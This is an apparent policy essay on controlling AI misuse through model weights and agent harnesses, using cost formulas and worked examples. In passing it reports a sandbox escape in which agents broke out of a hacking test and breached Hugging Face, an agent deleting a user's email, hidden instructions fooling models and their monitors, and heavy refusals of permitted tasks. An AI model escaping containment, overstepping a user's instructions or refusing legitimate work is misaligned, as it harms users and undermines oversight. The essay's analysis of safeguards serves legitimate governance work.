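Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (V4-Pro got less far in the attack, so a criminal would get less for the money.)

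The best closed models still have an important lead at hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at it than the strongest closed American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK test in July of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

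Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how quickly this can change. Z.AI released it in stages because of its possible misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tried it first, paying customers got access later, and Z.AI published the weights only after further safety checks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is, but it would still be useful to a criminal.

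In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That judgement now looks out of date.

Keeping weights secret also doesn't stop rivals from using distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has helped open-weight models catch up. A supplier can close accounts that seem to be collecting training data, but these may look a lot like the accounts of ordinary heavy users.

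### Can safeguards survive in the weights?

Releasing weights would be much safer if users couldn't remove the model's safeguards, but a small amount of further training can undo ordinary safety training. A more promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

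Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In their tests, a filtered model's advantage over an unfiltered one could disappear or even reverse. The disagreement is hard to settle while researchers measure tamper resistance in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix that by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

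Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer might remove much of the material on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at office work. Filtering is harder in computer security, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make them harder to remove.

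At present, a criminal may have few safeguards to remove. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Open-weight developers could build much stronger safeguards without solving the problem of removal, and these would at least stop people who don't know how to retrain a model.

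### The five tests, applied to both layers

| Test | Model weights | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Few controllers | Mostly passes. A handful of companies lead, though others catch up within months. | Mixed. A few makers set the defaults for popular products, but anyone can write a harness. |
| High cost of going around | Passes until a comparable open-weight model appears, then mostly fails. | Fails for a determined person, who can copy a harness for free. Ordinary users lose their settings and connections. |
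| Sight of the harmful act | Weak. The developer has to predict what millions of people might do with the model. | Strong inside the harness, which handles the request and the action together. The maker of a locally run harness may see nothing. |
| Power to stop it in time | Strong before release. After release, the developer can't stop copies from running. | Strong if the control is on and covers the agent's route. |
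| Low cost to harmless use | Weak if the developer withholds the model, because researchers and defenders lose it too. | Fairly good. Users face some delays, extra prompts and logs of private material. |

Withholding model weights can prevent beneficial uses that are easy to overlook. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hospitals and small firms may also need a model they can run on their own machines to keep private data in-house. A harness rule can preserve all of these uses and limit only what the agent can access.

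But that advantage is worth little if the people causing harm don't use the harness. A rough formula makes this easier to see:

harm prevented = share of use in governed harnesses × chance the control works × share that does not leave

A "governed" harness here is one that must ship with the control switched on. "Leaving" includes switching the control off, since the result is the same. The formula assumes that all use is equally risky and that people who leave are no more dangerous than before. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

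### A careless user with a popular agent

Suppose a man asks a popular agent to clear out his old email, but the agent misunderstands and starts deleting everything. OpenClaw did much the same to a Meta employee, who told it to stop.

Nobody would withhold a model from the public because it might delete someone's email. Better training could make the mistake rarer, but the model lacks information about which messages the user needs. The harness could require the user's approval before deleting more than 20 messages, or move them to a folder where the user can recover them for 30 days.

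Suppose 90% of such use happens in governed harnesses, the control works 80% of the time, and 95% of users keep it on. Then the rule prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of the harm. Few users have a reason to leave, because the control protects their own email.

A stricter control doesn't always prevent more harm. If the maker raised the control's success rate from 80% to 95% but annoyed so many people that only 80% kept it on, the rule would prevent 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 of the harm, which is also 68%.

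### A criminal with an open-weight model

Now suppose criminals want to use agents to break into small companies' computers. If only 10% of them stay in a governed harness, the same formula puts the harm prevented at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 7%. For those who write their own harness from the start, the share of use in governed harnesses is zero, so no harm is prevented.

Controls on weights might have helped before the criminal had a copy, when the developer could still have filtered the training data, released the model in stages or kept the weights private.

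The cost of hardware provides real but temporary protection against misuse of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest of these models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody else. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

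The remaining places to intervene are the websites that host weights, the companies that rent out computers, and the criminal's targets. A hosting site can remove a model that someone has modified for crime, though copies will survive. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run on their own machines. They suggest that the people and other agents these agents interact with could report incidents instead.

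Tracing the criminal is difficult for the same reason. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting recognisable text where a suspected agent will read it, then asking the model's supplier to find the account that received the text. This could catch someone who uses a hosted model, but it won't work if the criminal runs the model at home, because no supplier is involved.

### A laboratory using an unreleased model

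An AI company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. A rule that takes effect on release doesn't cover this internal use. Rules for public harnesses don't help either, because the company's researchers probably use their own harnesses.

This can be dangerous for people outside the company even if nobody releases the model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test called ExploitGym and breached Hugging Face's systems.

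Harness controls should, in principle, work best when one company owns the model, the harness and the computers, because it can put a monitor on every agent and stop any of them. But the company can also switch the controls off, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to do so, such as measuring what a model can do without safeguards.

If the company controlled its office assistants but exempted research, only 60% of its agents' use might be in governed harnesses. The formula would then give 0.6 × 0.8 × 1, or 48%, even if no employee evaded a control. The exempt research could easily be the most dangerous use, so the true figure might be much lower.

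A government could combine the two layers here. Model size is a good way to decide which companies to inspect, but inspectors would then have to examine the harnesses those companies use internally and check whether anyone can take a copy of the weights. They couldn't find out by testing the finished model whether last month's research agents had internet access.

### What tests before release can miss

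Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but they can test only with the harnesses they have. Liu describes an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of a set of coding problems at first and 95.1% when software ran it in a repeated loop, with no change to its weights. A test of the model's first answers would have badly underestimated what people could do with it.

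Such a large jump is less likely today, because testers now run models as agents, and the leading harnesses get similar average scores. But small improvements add up over a long task. Liu calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. If a new harness corrected half of the mistakes, the agent would get 99.5% of steps right and complete all 100 without a mistake about 61% of the time. A model that seemed too unreliable for a long attack might then become useful for one.

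A harness can also supply knowledge that the developer kept out of the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later. If a harness can search a collection of scientific papers, the model may not need to have been trained on them.

AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so its results probably underestimate them slightly. That level of effort is reasonable for a public comparison, but a criminal group with one target and six months to spare could try much harder.

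Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its tools or agent abilities change. A company with a closed model and its own harness can do this. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because it won't know when someone else builds a better harness. Agents also increasingly modify the software around them, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), so even a careful deployer may run a different harness from the one that passed the test.

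Testing only the harness would be just as incomplete. If an inspector approved OpenClaw with a model that refuses to help with crimes, the approval would mean little after a user switched to one that refuses nothing. Liu therefore wants institutions to evaluate the model and harness as a pair. Testing every pair would be impractical, but a harness maker could test the five or ten models most popular with its users and warn them about the rest.

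### How the two layers can help each other

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Researchers on advanced AI tend to look for dangers that go beyond any single use, such as a model that explains how to make a bomb. Agents need both kinds, because the same model may answer a dangerous question in one conversation and delete a company's files in another.

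Controls at each layer can also stop harmful actions that the other layer misses. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations that could each lead to a harmful action. If training stops 90 of these actions and the permission gate stops 80% of the remaining ten, two get through. Training alone would have let through ten, and the gate alone 20.

But this assumes that the gate is as good at catching the model's mistakes as it is at catching harmful actions in general. A well-written hidden instruction might fool both the model and a second model that checks its actions. If the gate caught only half of the remaining ten, five harmful actions would get through instead of two. So it's a good idea to include some controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a sandbox or a spending limit.

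Safeguards at one layer can also make up for weaknesses at another. A developer might filter dangerous biology out of the training data, while a laboratory's harness blocks the model from looking it up. A staged release could give makers of harnesses and browsers a few weeks to prepare for a model that is unusually good at hacking. Neither measure would stop someone who downloaded the weights and removed the controls, but both would protect people who use the ordinary product.

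### Would harness rules only move the risk elsewhere?

If a government required sandboxes and approval prompts, some users would switch to harnesses without them. They have plenty of choice, and one country's rule wouldn't bind every developer abroad. The objection is that the rule would burden honest people while the risk moved to ungoverned software.

This is largely correct for criminals but much less convincing for careless users. The Forrester analyst moved an assistant off Claude because of the price, and the team reviewing its own software switched after Claude Code and Codex didn't finish the job. These cases show that people will leave over a high price or a refusal, but not that they will leave over a sandbox, especially one that, like Claude Code's, reduces the number of approval prompts.

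The overall effect depends on who causes the harm. If careless users caused 80% of it and criminals 20%, the rule would prevent about 56% of all harm, using the earlier figures of 68% for careless users and 7% for criminals. If the shares were reversed, it would prevent only about 19%. Accidents are probably more common, but a few criminals could do more damage than thousands of accidentally deleted inboxes. A government that mainly fears a major attack shouldn't expect much from harness rules.

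Moving could also make people less safe than before, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the risk doubled for everyone who left. If 5% of users left, the benefit would fall from 68% to about 64%. If 90% left, total harm would rise by about 74%, making the rule worse than no rule. It therefore makes sense to start with controls that people barely notice.

Rules on weights have the same problem. If a country stopped its companies from releasing a model, users could wait a few months for a similar one from elsewhere. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House review of hacking risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones. If the review delayed closed models or made them more likely to refuse requests, some users would presumably switch to unreviewed open-weight models.

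A government could check whether a harness rule was moving the risk elsewhere. It could survey a sample of users before the rule took effect, and the same users six months later, about which harness they run and whether the sandbox is on. It could also ask banks and email companies whether attacks by agents had fallen. If most users kept the sandbox on but the attacks continued, the rule would probably be preventing accidents while criminals used something else.
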